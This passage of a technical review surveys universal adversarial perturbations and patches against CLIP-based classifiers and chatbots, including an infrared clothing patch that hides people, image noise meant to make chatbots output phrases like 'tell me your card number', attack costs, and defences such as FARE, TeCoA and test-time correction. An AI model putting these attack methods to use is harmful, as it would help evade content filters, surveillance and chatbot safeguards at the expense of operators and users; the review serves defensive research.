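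|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 49.9% | 0.025 | 74.0% | 69.2% |
| 32 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 55.9% | 0.020 | 82.9% | 73.6% |
| 64 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 96.0% | 0.015 | 89.7% | 75.6% |

Going from 32 to 64 encoders added 40.1 points for the patch but only 2.0 for the L∞ perturbation. Most of the patch's gain probably came from the weaker penalty, which allows a larger patch, since there is no obvious reason why extra encoders would help patches so much more.

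Huang and colleagues don't report how much of the image the patches cover, but the formula suggests that the limit is weak. A 224 by 224 mask has 50,176 values, so covering another tenth of the image adds about 0.15 to the loss with the strongest penalty, 0.10 with the middle one and 0.05 with the weakest. With the weakest penalty, this enlargement lowers the total loss if it reduces the average similarity between clean and patched embeddings by more than 0.05. Covering the whole image would add only 0.50, while the similarity starts at 1 and can fall as low as −1. The smoothness term doesn't rule out a huge patch either, because a mask with the same value everywhere has no variation.

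The mask can be partly transparent. A value of 0.2 across the entire image incurs the same penalty as a solid patch over a fifth of it, but produces a faint overlay that nobody could print as a sticker. The penalty alone doesn't prevent such a mask, though the optimised masks may look nothing like this.

We would expect the 96.0% result if the patch hid most of the picture. The patch reduced accuracy roughly to chance even on STL-10, where the 32-encoder patch caused a loss of only 15.3%, and it did about as much damage to two encoders trained to resist attacks. A small patch could also produce these results, so someone with the finished mask needs to measure its area by adding up the mask's values and dividing by 50,176, the number of pixels in the image.

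The 16-encoder patch had the strongest size penalty, so its 49.9% is probably the best evidence of the three about small patches. It did much less damage than the L∞ perturbation on STL-10 (10.9% compared with 46.8%), but slightly more when the task was finding captions for MSCOCO images (64.2% compared with 63.7%). This again suggests that a patch is less effective on short lists of very different classes. But this patch's area is also unknown, so we can't compare it with AdvCLIP's 3%.

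The L2 results have a milder form of the same problem. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the largest perturbation allowed by the L∞ limit of 12/255 has an L2 size of about 18.3. A perturbation of that size would add 0.46 to the L2 attack's loss for the smallest pool and 0.27 for the largest. An experimenter could separate the effect of a larger pool from that of a weaker penalty by giving all three pools the same fixed L2 limit or patch area.

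### A physical patch for infrared cameras

*Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* moves a universal patch from digital images onto a person's clothes. It attacks CLIP encoders adapted to infrared images, which show heat instead of visible light. The patch, called UCGP (Universal Curved-Grid Patch), consists of curved lines on a 5 by 5 grid. It uses simple connected curves because they are easier to make and attach than a pattern of individual pixels. The attacker chooses which cells to draw and how much to bend each edge.

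The attacker can read the encoder's embeddings but doesn't have its weights or gradients, so the search works by trial and error:

1. Collect the embeddings of clean images of people, and find their average $\mu$ and the main directions $U$ in which they vary.
2. Draw a set of candidate patches and paste each one onto the people in the images, with random changes in position, angle, brightness and the folds of the cloth.
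3. Score each candidate by how far it moves the embeddings outside the normal range for people and how much it disturbs their neighbour relations, with a penalty for patches that are large or stand out from their surroundings.
4. Combine and alter the better candidates to make new ones, and repeat for 100 generations.

The main part of the score, for a patched image with embedding $z'$, is

$$r=\big\|(I-UU^{\top})(z'-\mu)\big\|_2^2$$

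This counts only movement outside the directions in which images of people normally differ, such as pose and distance. On the main encoder, the success rate fell from 94.3% to 35.0% without it, and to 68.3% without the neighbour term, which is similar in purpose to AdvCLIP's.

In digital tests on 300 images of people, the patch made OpenAI's ViT-L/14 assign a class other than "person" 94.3% of the time. The best of three earlier infrared patch designs succeeded 22.7% of the time. Patches made for each of the other three encoders succeeded between 34.3% and 61.7% of the time.

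The curved grid seems to be a large part of the reason, since a version that optimised individual pixels reached only 30.3% on ViT-L/14. However, a search without gradients is poorly suited to thousands of separate pixels, so an attacker with the encoder's weights might do much better by optimising pixels individually.

For the physical test, the team used the same grid as in the digital tests, with no further optimisation. They built it from cold patches that stay at 24°C and attached it to an inner layer of clothing. The outer layer hid it from view, but it still showed up clearly in infrared. They filmed the wearer from several angles and counted how often the encoder failed to recognise a person. The attack succeeded 70.8% of the time indoors, at distances of 6.2 to 11.0 metres, and 74.0% of the time outdoors, at 7.8 to 12.6 metres.

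These results are encouraging for an attacker, but they cover a narrow case. For each scene, the team took three frames a second from about 80 to 90 seconds of video, which gives at most about 270 frames, many of them nearly identical. They don't describe a physical trial with a plain cold patch, so some of the failures could come from covering part of the body. The patch also has to be fairly large, with sides a quarter of the person's height.

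*Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* uses "universal" in a limited sense, since each patch is for one kind of object. In digital tests, the patches succeeded 98.7% of the time for dogs, 61.0% for cars and 56.0% for bicycles. The encoders had been fine-tuned on labelled infrared images, so the classifiers weren't strictly zero-shot.

Transfer to other encoders was weak. The averages for patches made on OpenAI's encoder include results on that same encoder, and excluding those results lowers the averages from 31–51% to 8–35%.

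Zhou's team, Huang's team and the designers of the boundary-crossing patch all used digital patches against CLIP on ordinary photographs. Research on "physical" patches may not involve printing either. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) trains patches against vision-language models and object detectors, including some detectors that find objects from a text description. It adds losses meant to keep the patches physically realisable, but the experimenters paste them into the images by computer, so the tests leave out the effects of a real printer, camera and lighting.

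## What would an attack on a deployed system cost and require?

An attacker can compute a universal perturbation for CLIP in seven hours to eight days on one GPU, or download a finished one for free. Using it on a deployed system is harder, because the attacker has to edit the image before the encoder receives it, and the pattern has to survive any resizing and compression on the way. In published tests, universal perturbations often changed the output of search engines and chatbots but rarely produced the exact words the attacker wanted.

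### Computing time

Most of the cost comes from gradients. One pass through ImageNet takes about 1.28 million image gradients for every encoder used per step. A per-image attack with 100 steps takes 100 gradients for each picture, so the two cost the same at

$$\frac{1{,}280{,}000}{100}=12{,}800\ \text{images}$$

An attacker with fewer images than the break-even point uses less compute by attacking each one separately. The break-even point stays the same if both attacks use the same number of encoders per step, but it rises to about 205,000 images if the universal attack uses 16 encoders and the per-image attack uses one.

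Huang and colleagues measured the computing time for their pool of 16 surrogate encoders. The last column of the table uses an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour.

| Encoders used per step | Image gradients | GPU-days | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 million | 0.3 | $20 |
| 4 | 5.1 million | 2.3 | $170 |
| 8 | 10.2 million | 2.5 | $180 |
| 12 | 15.4 million | 7.6 | $550 |
| 16 | 20.5 million | 8.0 | $580 |

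The times rise unevenly, probably because of practical delays such as communication between GPUs and loading model weights. Using one encoder per step worked about as well as using all 16, so an attacker has little reason to go beyond the setup in the first row. The 64-encoder pool probably takes longer than any of these runs, since it uses 16 encoders per step and includes much larger models.

At the speed in the first row, computing a gradient takes about 0.02 seconds, and a 100-step attack on one picture takes about two seconds. Per-image attacks are therefore quick for anyone with a few pictures and a GPU. A universal pattern is more useful when the attacker can't compute anything at the moment of use, as with live video, or has a very large number of images.

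Some universal attacks need fewer gradients. UnivIntruder, the attack in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, takes 5,000 steps with 64 images each, or 320,000 gradients, which lowers the break-even point to 3,200 images.

A universal pattern can also reduce the number of queries that a query-based attack needs. In UnivIntruder's test on a ResNet-50, one such attack needed an average of 10,522 queries per image. Starting from the universal pattern lowered the average to 2,350, and half of the images needed no more than 12. Many services would notice or block ten thousand queries about one image, but a dozen would look like ordinary use.

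### Ready-made patterns

Huang and colleagues published X-TransferBench, an open-source package of finished perturbations, so others don't have to compute their own. A user installs it, picks a perturbation by name and adds it to a batch of images with a few lines of code. The universal attack then takes less computation than a per-image attack, even for a single image. However, a downloaded targeted perturbation only works for the text its makers chose.

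The collection is just as convenient for defenders. A company choosing between two encoders can add the same pattern to its own test images and compare the losses in accuracy, without running an attack. Huang and colleagues released the patterns for this purpose and argue that the benefits far outweigh the risks. That seems reasonable, since the surrogate encoders are already public and making the patterns takes so little computation. But a model that resists the published patterns may still fail against new ones, particularly if its developers trained it on the published ones.

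### How UnivIntruder works

UnivIntruder uses one public CLIP encoder, a ViT-B/32, to attack systems that may have nothing to do with CLIP. The attacker needs a collection of public images and a list of the victim's class names, one of which is the target. Each step works as follows:

1. Add the pattern $\delta$ to a batch of images, then apply the random changes described earlier, such as small rotations and blanked-out rectangles. Call the combined transformation $T$.
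2. Find how the image's embedding has moved: $D_x=f_I(T(x+\delta))-f_I(x)$.
3. For each class name $k$, find the step from the text for the image's own label, $t_x$, to the text for that class: $D_k=f_T(t_k)-f_T(t_x)$.
4. Change the pattern so that $D_x$ points more towards the target's step and less towards the others, then clip it to the budget.

The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{\exp\big(\cos(D_x,D_{\text{target}})\big)}{\sum_k\exp\big(\cos(D_x,D_k)\big)}$$

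Suppose the image shows a beagle and the target is "truck". The attack succeeds to the extent that the pattern moves the image's embedding in the same direction as changing "beagle" to "truck" moves the text's embedding. Subtracting the clean image's embedding helps remove quirks of the attacker's images. If they all have a blue tint, for instance, the tint affects both the clean and altered embeddings and roughly cancels out. Without the subtraction, the pattern might partly compensate for the tint and work less well on other images.

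The team removed each component in turn to see how much it contributed. The table gives success rates at a budget of 32/255, averaged over four families of ordinary classifiers.

| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 97% | 95% | 73% |
| Embeddings instead of differences | 97% | 87% | 58% |
| No class names except the target | 75% | 72% | 19% |
| No random transformations | 42% | 42% | 5% |

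The random transformations matter most, because without them the pattern seems to depend on details that only the surrogate encoder responds to. The other class names make the most difference on ImageNet, where the target has 999 competitors. The attacker's list doesn't need to be exact. Replacing names with clumsy paraphrases, such as "jet-powered aircraft" for "airplane", lowered success by at most five points.

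At a large perturbation budget of 32/255, the mean success rate on Caltech-101 was 85.8%. Success falls quickly at smaller budgets. On ImageNet, the average rate over seven families of classifier fell from 69.7% at 32/255 to 30.4% at 16/255. On CIFAR-10, the rate at 16/255 was 71.1%. Success also depends on the target label. Attacks targeting "Labrador retriever" on ImageNet succeeded only 23.0% of the time, even at 32/255.

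### Search engines and commercial chatbots

To test commercial services, the UnivIntruder team made a pattern with the target "hen" without querying the services. They limited the perturbation to 16/255, added the pattern to 100 random ImageNet images, and submitted the images by hand.

The success rates on image search were 84% for Baidu, 79% for JD, 68% for Taobao and 53% for Google. These figures include hens, other birds and objects that looked partly like hens, such as a purse with a hen pattern. When the team counted only hens, the rate was still above 40% on all four services. Birds make up about 6% of ImageNet's classes, so a few of the images may have returned birds without any attack. That is too few to explain the results, but it could account for much of the 6% to 12% that earlier attacks achieved on Google.

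The team also asked three chatbots to classify what was in each image, and sorted the answers into five groups.

| Answer | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the target | 52% | 34% | 16% |
| The target and the real object | 28% | 30% | 38% |
| Something else | 4% | 6% | 4% |
| Both, with the target described as an unnatural layer | 0% | 10% | 24% |
| Only the real object | 16% | 20% | 18% |

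The reported success rates of 80%, 64% and 54% combine the first two rows. GPT-4o named only the hen in 16% of cases, and named both the hen and the real object in more than twice as many. All the percentages in the table are even numbers, which would be unusual for samples of 100 and suggests that the team may have used 50 images per chatbot. With 50 images, the margin of error on these success rates would be between 11 and 14 percentage points.

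The pattern worked better on commercial services than on ordinary ImageNet classifiers, where the rate at this budget was 30.4%, probably mainly because success was scored differently. A classifier has to rank "hen" above every other class, whereas a chatbot's answer counts if it mentions a hen at all. "Hen" was among the classifiers' top five labels 68.0% of the time, which is much closer to the commercial results. "Hen" was also the most successful of the five targets the team tried on ImageNet, so another target might have done worse.

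All three chatbots have since been replaced. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) describes a later attack that also uses one fixed pattern per target. It learns a good starting pattern from many targets, because the result for each new target depends heavily on where the optimisation starts. On images not used to make the pattern, the attack improved on the best earlier universal attack by 23.7% for GPT-4o and 19.9% for Gemini-2.0. These models are old too, and there seems to be no published test of a universal perturbation on the commercial chatbots in use at the end of 2026.

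### Open chatbots built on CLIP encoders

Researchers can examine open chatbots more closely because they know which image encoder each one uses. Huang and colleagues tested their strongest L∞ pattern, made with 64 encoders at 12/255, on four open chatbots. The table gives the relative loss in caption quality or in accuracy on questions about images.

| Chatbot | MSCOCO captions | Flickr30K captions | OK-VQA questions | VizWiz questions | Mean |
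|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 64.1% | 52.8% | 53.7% | 67.3% | 59.5% |
| OpenFlamingo-3B | 53.3% | 46.8% | 28.3% | 41.7% | 42.5% |
| LLaVA-7B | 29.6% | 24.7% | 31.5% | 40.3% | 31.5% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 28.6% | 25.7% | 17.6% | 4.0% | 19.0% |

The overall mean loss is 38.1%, about half the 75.6% that the same pattern caused in zero-shot classification. A chatbot can answer some questions from their wording alone, and a caption can be partly right, whereas a classifier's label is either right or wrong.

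The damage depends on more than the image encoder. BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4 use the same encoder, yet BLIP-2 lost three times as much. They differ in image size, language model and how they pass the image to the language model, so measuring a product's vulnerability requires testing the whole product.

### Disrupting an answer and controlling it

Attackers who want a particular answer face a harder task. Huang and colleagues also gave the chatbots images with targeted patterns, each made for one of ten target texts. On MSCOCO captioning, these patterns did more damage than the untargeted one. OpenFlamingo's loss was 70.7%, compared with 53.3%. But the captions didn't resemble the target texts much. Their average scores on BLEU-4, which measures shared wording and gives 100 for identical texts, were 17.8 for OpenFlamingo, 14.2 for LLaVA and 11.3 for MiniGPT-4. Huang and colleagues say the answers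 closely match the target, but with averages this low, only a minority can.

Liu and Lao (2026), in *VisInject*, measured disruption and control separately. They chose seven phrases, such as "tell me your card number", and for each optimised an image to make several open chatbots output the phrase whatever the user asked. This took 7 to 19 minutes per image on one H200 GPU. They then used AnyAttack, a published neural network, to turn each image into faint noise with a budget of 16/255. They added the noise to seven photographs, documents and screenshots, and asked the chatbots 15 ordinary questions about each.

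The noise changed 66.4% of 6,615 answers, but only 50 answers (0.756%) contained anything related to the target phrase, and two contained the phrase itself. In one partial success, a chatbot described a shipping bill as a payment receipt with an account number, while the target phrase mentioned a card number.

The 66.4% figure covers four chatbots, three of which changed almost every answer, while BLIP-2 changed none. Liu and Lao counted any noticeable change in wording. A language model they used as a judge found a substantial change in 56% to 79% of the answers from the three affected chatbots. Testing the same photographs with random noise would show how much of this change depends on the attack.

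Liu and Lao also report that disruption rose from 50.0% to 66.2% and then 74.7% as they increased the number of surrogate chatbots from two to three and then four. But they tested each pattern on its own surrogates, and BLIP-2's falling share of those surrogates, from a half to a third to a quarter, explains the whole increase.

UnivIntruder's results probably differ because its target was less detailed. It tried to make chatbots identify a hen, and CLIP-type encoders represent that kind of concept well. Liu and Lao wanted a specific sentence, and they think AnyAttack's conversion into noise loses much of the detail. Optimising the noise directly might therefore give the attacker more control over the wording.

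The difficulty of attacking a zero-shot classifier depends partly on the attacker's aim. To get a banned picture past a filter, an attacker only has to change its label to any permitted class. It is harder to make a picture of one product appear under another product's name, because the attack must produce that specific label.

### Editing the image

Someone uploading their own pictures to a shop, a search engine or a moderated website can easily edit them first. An attacker who can't edit the file, as with a security camera, would need a physical patch.

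Some systems read several images at once, and an attacker may control only a few of them. *LAMP* considers an attacker who places adverts or comments on a web page that a chatbot will read. Its attack trains the pattern to draw the chatbot's attention from the clean images to the perturbed ones. With patterns on two images, it succeeded 75.8% of the time on average across seven chatbots, compared with 56.3% for the best earlier attacks. Any wrong answer counts as a success, so the rate may include questions the chatbots would have got wrong anyway. A zero-shot classifier labels each image separately, so an attacker can affect only the images they have edited.

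### Visible noise

The attacker also needs a setting where a faint texture won't raise suspicion. In the UnivIntruder study, ten volunteers with expertise in adversarial attacks looked at 100 perturbed images. At 16/255, they rated nearly all of the images as normal and judged the pattern invisible in 64.5%. At 32/255, they could usually see the pattern but still rated only 32.7% of the images as abnormal. This suggests that most people would overlook a pattern at 12/255, especially on a website where grainy pictures are common. But the study was small and tested only one kind of pattern, and Huang and colleagues' patterns contain building-like shapes and text-like marks that may stand out more.

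Chatbots can detect the pattern too. GPT-4o described the target as an unnatural layer in 24% of the UnivIntruder tests. When Liu and Lao gave GPT-4o one of their two fully successful images, its response mentioned distortion, identified the original content correctly and didn't include the target phrase. They ran this trial only once and didn't keep the transcript.

### Resizing and compression

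Resizing an image can remove most of an adversarial pattern before it reaches the encoder. Suppose an attacker adds fine noise of ±12 steps to a square photograph 2,240 pixels wide, and the system shrinks it to 224 pixels. Each new pixel is the average of 100 old ones, so if the noise values are unrelated, they mostly cancel and leave about 1.2 steps. The attacker can avoid this by making the pattern at 224 pixels and enlarging it tenfold before adding it, but has to know roughly how the system will crop and resize the image. Huang and colleagues rescaled the pattern to fit each chatbot when they tested ones with larger inputs, so their results apply to an attacker who has this knowledge.

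BLIP-2 may have resisted the *VisInject* attack partly because it shrank the images from 448 pixels to 224. Liu and Lao also suggest that AnyAttack's noise doesn't suit BLIP-2, or that BLIP-2 is naturally robust because it compresses each image into just 32 vectors before the language model receives it. Natural robustness seems unlikely to be the main reason, because BLIP-2 was the most vulnerable of the four chatbots in Huang and colleagues' tests, which used a smaller budget. None of BLIP-2's 2,205 answers changed in the *VisInject* test, which is suspicious and could be due to a fault in the test.

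The evidence on compression is indirect. The UnivIntruder paper measured how far the embeddings of clean and perturbed images moved after strong JPEG compression, blurring, rotation by up to 15 degrees and other changes. The perturbed images' embeddings moved about as little as the clean images' did. Erasing the pattern should have moved them back towards the embeddings of the clean photographs, so the pattern probably survived.

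The results on commercial services also suggest this, because these services probably resize and recompress uploaded images. A more direct test would compress and resize the same perturbed images by known amounts and measure zero-shot accuracy at each setting. It should include clean images processed the same way, because strong compression alone lowers CLIP's accuracy.

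## Which defences reduce the damage?

Fine-tuning CLIP's image encoder on attacked images is the best-supported defence. On two encoders trained this way, universal L∞ patterns caused mean relative accuracy losses of 7% and 13%, compared with about 76% on ordinary encoders. But fine-tuning also lowers accuracy on clean images and helps much less against other kinds of pattern. Defences that correct each image as it arrives need little or no training, and their reported results are often better, but those results are mainly for per-image attacks.

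### Fine-tuning the encoder

In adversarial fine-tuning, the defender repeatedly computes a per-image perturbation that does as much harm as possible to the current encoder, then adjusts the encoder's weights to reduce that harm. The two main versions for CLIP measure harm differently.

TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), which Mao and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses the classification loss, $\ell_{\text{class}}$, that per-image attackers normally maximise. The defender looks for the image encoder $f_I$ that minimises

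$$\sum_i\ \max_{\|z-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \ell_{\text{class}}\big(f_I(z),\,y_i\big)$$

The maximum is the attack on image $x_i$, and the loss is low when the attacked image stays closer to its own class text than to the others. Schlarmann and colleagues point out that because the class texts all come from ImageNet, the fine-tuning can badly distort embeddings in ways that matter for other class lists.

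Their own method, FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), doesn't use text. The defender keeps a copy of the original encoder, $f_{\text{org}}$, and minimises

$$\sum_i\ \max_{\|z-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \big\|f_I(z)-f_{\text{org}}(x_i)\big\|_2^2$$

This loss is nearly the opposite of the clean-embedding loss, because the defender trains the encoder to keep the altered image's embedding near the clean one. The clean image is also an allowed value of $z$, so a low loss keeps clean embeddings close to where they were.

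Schlarmann and colleagues prove that a small change in the embedding can cause only a small change in its similarity to any text. The same inequality covers an attacked image:

$$\big|\cos(f_I(z),f_T(t))-\cos(f_{\text{org}}(x),f_T(t))\big|\ \le\ \frac{2\,\|f_I(z)-f_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2}{\max\big(\|f_I(z)\|_2,\|f_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2\big)}$$

Suppose the original encoder's embedding of the beagle photograph has length 10, and the fine-tuned encoder's embedding of the attacked photograph is within 0.1 of it (invented figures). The photograph's similarity to any class description can then change by at most 0.02. *Dog* originally led *cat* by 0.05, and the attack can shrink that lead by at most 0.04, so the label stays the same. The bound holds for any class list, but similar breeds have smaller leads, so the embedding must move less to keep their labels unchanged.

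Fine-tuning takes much less computation than training CLIP. Schlarmann and colleagues used two passes through ImageNet, which they estimate took about 0.2% of the computation used for the original training.

### Universal perturbations on fine-tuned encoders

Huang and colleagues tested their universal perturbations on a TeCoA encoder and a FARE encoder, both fine-tuned at a budget of 2/255. The table gives the relative accuracy loss.

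| Dataset | TeCoA, L∞ | FARE, L∞ | TeCoA, L2 | FARE, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 17.9% | 33.0% | 46.4% | 71.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5.7% | 23.7% | 46.0% | 93.1% |
| Food101 | 12.6% | 17.9% | 34.6% | 64.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.7% | 14.2% | 27.0% | 76.1% |
| SUN397 | 4.8% | 6.4% | 21.6% | 56.3% |
| ImageNet | 3.0% | 5.9% | 13.9% | 47.4% |
| Stanford Cars | 4.2% | 4.5% | 19.5% | 34.3% |
| STL-10 | 1.2% | 1.9% | 6.9% | 23.2% |
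| Mean | 6.6% | 13.4% | 27.0% | 58.3% |

The paper doesn't state which encoder pool produced these patterns. It was probably the pool of 64, whose patterns caused mean losses of 75.6% (L∞) and 89.7% (L2) on the nine ordinary encoders.

Training at 2/255 protects even against a pattern at 12/255. One likely reason is that fine-tuning makes the encoder less sensitive to small pixel changes of every kind. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, added random noise to clean images and found that the embeddings moved orders of magnitude less after adversarial fine-tuning. FARE encoders kept more of their sensitivity than TeCoA encoders, which fits FARE's larger losses in the table.

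Huang and colleagues think the L2 patterns do more damage because both encoders were trained only against L∞ attacks. That may be right, but the L2 patterns may simply be stronger, since they have no fixed maximum size and also did more damage to ordinary encoders. Patches reduced accuracy by about 96% on both encoders, but they may have hidden most of the picture.

Zhou and colleagues tried three defences against their AdvCLIP patch: adding noise to the images, pruning the network, and adversarially training the downstream model that uses CLIP's embeddings. They concluded that pre-trained encoders need new defences. Adversarially training the downstream model leaves the encoder as vulnerable as before, and a zero-shot classifier has no downstream model to train.

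The biggest gap in the evidence is that the attackers computed their patterns on other encoders. Per-image perturbations computed on ordinary CLIP rarely transfer to robust encoders, so poor transfer may explain much of why the L∞ losses are low. Anyone can download the FARE and TeCoA encoders and compute a new pattern on them.

Per-image attacks directly on fine-tuned encoders do far more damage. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned their own TeCoA and FARE encoders with a perturbation budget of 4/255, then attacked them with the same budget. Mean accuracy over 16 datasets fell from 35.6% to 10.0% for TeCoA and from 46.2% to 3.7% for FARE. A universal pattern with that budget would do less harm, but universal attacks usually use a budget three times as large.

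### The cost in clean accuracy

Xing and colleagues measured a mean clean accuracy of 61.5% for ordinary CLIP, 51.0% for FARE and 40.3% for TeCoA, with the latter two fine-tuned at 1/255. On Food101, accuracy fell from 83.9% for ordinary CLIP to 55.3% for FARE and 30.0% for TeCoA. On Tiny ImageNet, which they used for fine-tuning, it rose from 57.6% to 73.6% for FARE and 70.9% for TeCoA. These results support Schlarmann's explanation that TeCoA distorts unfamiliar classes, and suggest that FARE has a milder form of the same problem.

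Encoders fine-tuned on the full ImageNet may lose less performance on clean images. When Schlarmann and colleagues used such encoders in LLaVA, its average clean score on four captioning and question-answering tests fell from 76.2 to 71.1 with FARE and to 61.6 with TeCoA.

Multiplying Xing's clean accuracies by the share of accuracy retained in Huang's tests roughly estimates the trade-off. The two teams used different encoders and datasets, so the estimate is useful mainly for showing the broad pattern.

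| Encoder | Clean images | With L∞ pattern | With L2 pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 61.5% | 15.0% | 6.3% |
| FARE | 51.0% | 44.2% | 21.3% |
| TeCoA | 40.3% | 37.6% | 29.4% |

FARE labels more images correctly than TeCoA under the L∞ pattern because it starts from a higher accuracy, even though it loses twice as large a share of that accuracy. On these figures, switching from ordinary CLIP to FARE raises overall accuracy only if more than about a quarter of all images carry the L∞ pattern. For TeCoA, the threshold is nearly half. Few services face that many attacks, but the operator of a filter for banned pictures may care more about the rare attacked image than about average accuracy.

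### Correcting each image as it arrives

Test-time defences act when the classifier receives an image and leave most or all of the encoder's weights unchanged. The table gives mean accuracy with and without four of these defences.

| Defence | Attacks in the main tests | Budget | Attacked images | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | Per-image | 1/255 | 2.7% → 39.2% | 61.5% → 59.8% |
| COLA | Per-image | 1/255 | 2.4% → 46.2% | 59.6% → 62.0% |
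| Backdoor probe | Per-image | 1/255 | 1.0% → 52.3% | 63.6% → 61.1% |
| ATAC | Per-image | 4/255 | 0.1% → 80.9% | 62.6% → 60.2% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the teams used different encoders and between 9 and 16 datasets. COLA's budget is inferred from baseline results that match Xing's at 1/255.

TTC (test-time counterattacks), from Xing and colleagues, answers one perturbation with another. It relies on what they call false stability: a little random noise $n$ moves the embedding of an attacked image less than that of a clean one. The defender measures

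$$\tau=\frac{\|f_I(x+n)-f_I(x)\|_2}{\|f_I(x)\|_2}$$

and treats the image as suspicious if $\tau$ is below 0.2. Two gradient steps then push the embedding as far as possible from its current position, with a budget of 4/255. The defender doesn't know where the clean embedding was, only that the present one is probably wrong. Random noise of the same size raised accuracy to just 3.9%, so the direction of the push matters.

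Test-time counterattack (TTC) needs more steps against stronger attacks, and the extra steps lower accuracy on clean images. At an attack budget of 4/255, TTC with five steps reached 20.6% accuracy on attacked images, but clean accuracy on ImageNet fell from 59.7% to 34.0%.

TTC may not detect a universal pattern. Xing and colleagues attribute false stability to the per-image search, which moves each image along its own steepest direction until random noise has little effect. A universal pattern doesn't follow any one image's steepest direction, so random noise could still have its usual effect and $\tau$ could look normal. The counter-perturbation is also only a third as large as a universal pattern at 12/255.

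COLA, the method in *Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment*, realigns the image with the class texts. The defender finds the main directions $U_C$ in which the class texts vary and discards the rest of the image embedding:

$$\Pi(z)=U_CU_C^{\top}z$$

The defender then makes several crops and flips of the image and has a language model write several descriptions of each class. Optimal transport matches these views to each class's descriptions so that the total distance between them is as small as possible, and the defender chooses the class with the smallest total.

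The projection alone may contribute little. If the retained directions include every class text $w_k$, then $\Pi(z)\cdot w_k=z\cdot w_k$ for every class, so the projection doesn't change how the classes rank for a single image. It also keeps the harmful part of a universal shift, which lies along differences between class texts. Any benefit must come from dropping some text directions or from the extra views and descriptions. The descriptions probably also explain why clean accuracy rose.

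The 2026 method in *Backdoor as Probe* is especially relevant here because it looks for a shift that many attacks share. A backdoor is a hidden rule in a network that links a trigger to a chosen response. The defender plants one deliberately:

1. Attack 1,000 ImageNet images separately, and average the resulting change in the activations of one middle layer.
2. Keep the part of this average that lies in directions clean images hardly use. Call it the trigger, $t$.
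3. Choose an output direction $y$ that clean images also hardly use, and add $yt^{\top}/\|t\|_2^2$ to the layer's weights, so that $t$ now produces $y$.
4. For each new image, measure the layer's response along $y$. If it exceeds a threshold, adjust the image with two steps away from its current embedding and one step towards the range of clean activations.

The edit needs no training, and most clean images skip the last step. A clean image takes 3.75 milliseconds to process, compared with 3.37 for undefended CLIP, and an attacked image takes 57. Since the average of 1,000 separate attacks works as a trigger, those attacks must share part of their effect. A universal pattern might produce an even more uniform response, or one in a different direction that the probe doesn't detect.

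The method in *ATAC* corrects the embedding directly. It rotates and flips the image to make five new views, on the theory that this weakens the attack. If the five embeddings have all moved in a similar direction from the original, the defender moves the embedding seven times the average distance in that direction. (The printed formula has the opposite sign, which would move the embedding away from the views.)

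On CIFAR-100, CLIP with ATAC labelled 86.3% of attacked images correctly, which is surprisingly high given that undefended CLIP labels only 57.1% of clean images correctly. *ATAC* explains that the attacker uses the true label to push the image directly away from its class. The defender can reverse that push, and so benefits from the attacker's knowledge of the right answer.

### Attacks closer to the universal ones

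The clean-embedding loss doesn't use labels, so an attack based on it can't reveal them. *ATAC* includes a per-image attack of this kind, which maximises the distance between the attacked and clean embeddings. Across six datasets, accuracy with the defence was 81.4% under the ordinary attack and 37.5% under this one, compared with 10.0% for undefended CLIP. The 37.5% figure is a better guide to performance against universal perturbations, though still an indirect one. Rotated views might weaken a fixed pattern, but an attacker can include random rotations in the optimisation, as UnivIntruder does.

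*Backdoor as Probe* reports similar label-free tests on ImageNet at 4/255. Depending on the attack algorithm, accuracy was 42.4% or 40.0% with the probe and 10.2% or 1.6% with TTC. The probe's lead is encouraging because the defender built it from attacks that used labels and had a quarter of the budget.

Larger perturbation budgets may be a more serious problem. The same paper tests two attacks on LLaVA at 16/255, scoring captions out of 100. The probe raised the scores of attacked images only from 21.1 to 24.6 for one attack and from 19.1 to 23.6 for the other. Captioning differs from classification, but these results suggest that success at 1/255 or 4/255 may not carry over to a universal pattern at 12/255.

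Attackers who know about a defence can also design attacks against it. In *ATAC*'s tests at 4/255 over six datasets, such attacks cut accuracy from 76.7% to 7.2% with the ATAC defence and from 16.5% to 1.3% with TTC. An adaptive attack on the backdoor probe lowered ImageNet accuracy from 39.6% to 27.2%. It was designed to fool the edited encoder while keeping the probe's response low, but its formula leaves out the correction step, so an attack that included this step might lower accuracy further.

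Operators can combine test-time defences with fine-tuning. Adding TTC, a test-time defence, to an encoder fine-tuned with FARE raised its accuracy under per-image attacks at 1/255 from 20.0% to 33.9% and lowered clean accuracy by about one point.

### Detecting attacked images

An operator who can reject images or send them to a person doesn't need to recover the right label. To improve on their rough distance-based detector, Krakover and colleagues use CLIP to compare each image with ten texts, such as "An image with unnatural texture" and "An image with corrupted pixels". They use 200 clean images to learn how the ten similarities normally vary together, then combine the similarities into a single score.

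The measure of success is again the AUROC, the probability that a random attacked image scores higher than a random clean one. The ranges below cover four victim classifiers. Every attack has a perturbation limit of 8/255 except DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, which search for the smallest change that causes a misclassification.

| Per-image attack | How it works | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | One gradient step | 93.8–99.6% |
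| PGD | Repeated gradient steps | 95.4–99.7% |
| BIM | Repeated gradient steps | 83.2–99.4% |
| AutoAttack | A set of several attacks | 96.8–99.8% |
| Square | Random search without gradients | 93.6–98.2% |
| DeepFool | Smallest change | 63.5–85.6% |
| Carlini–Wagner | Smallest change | 62.8–86.3% |

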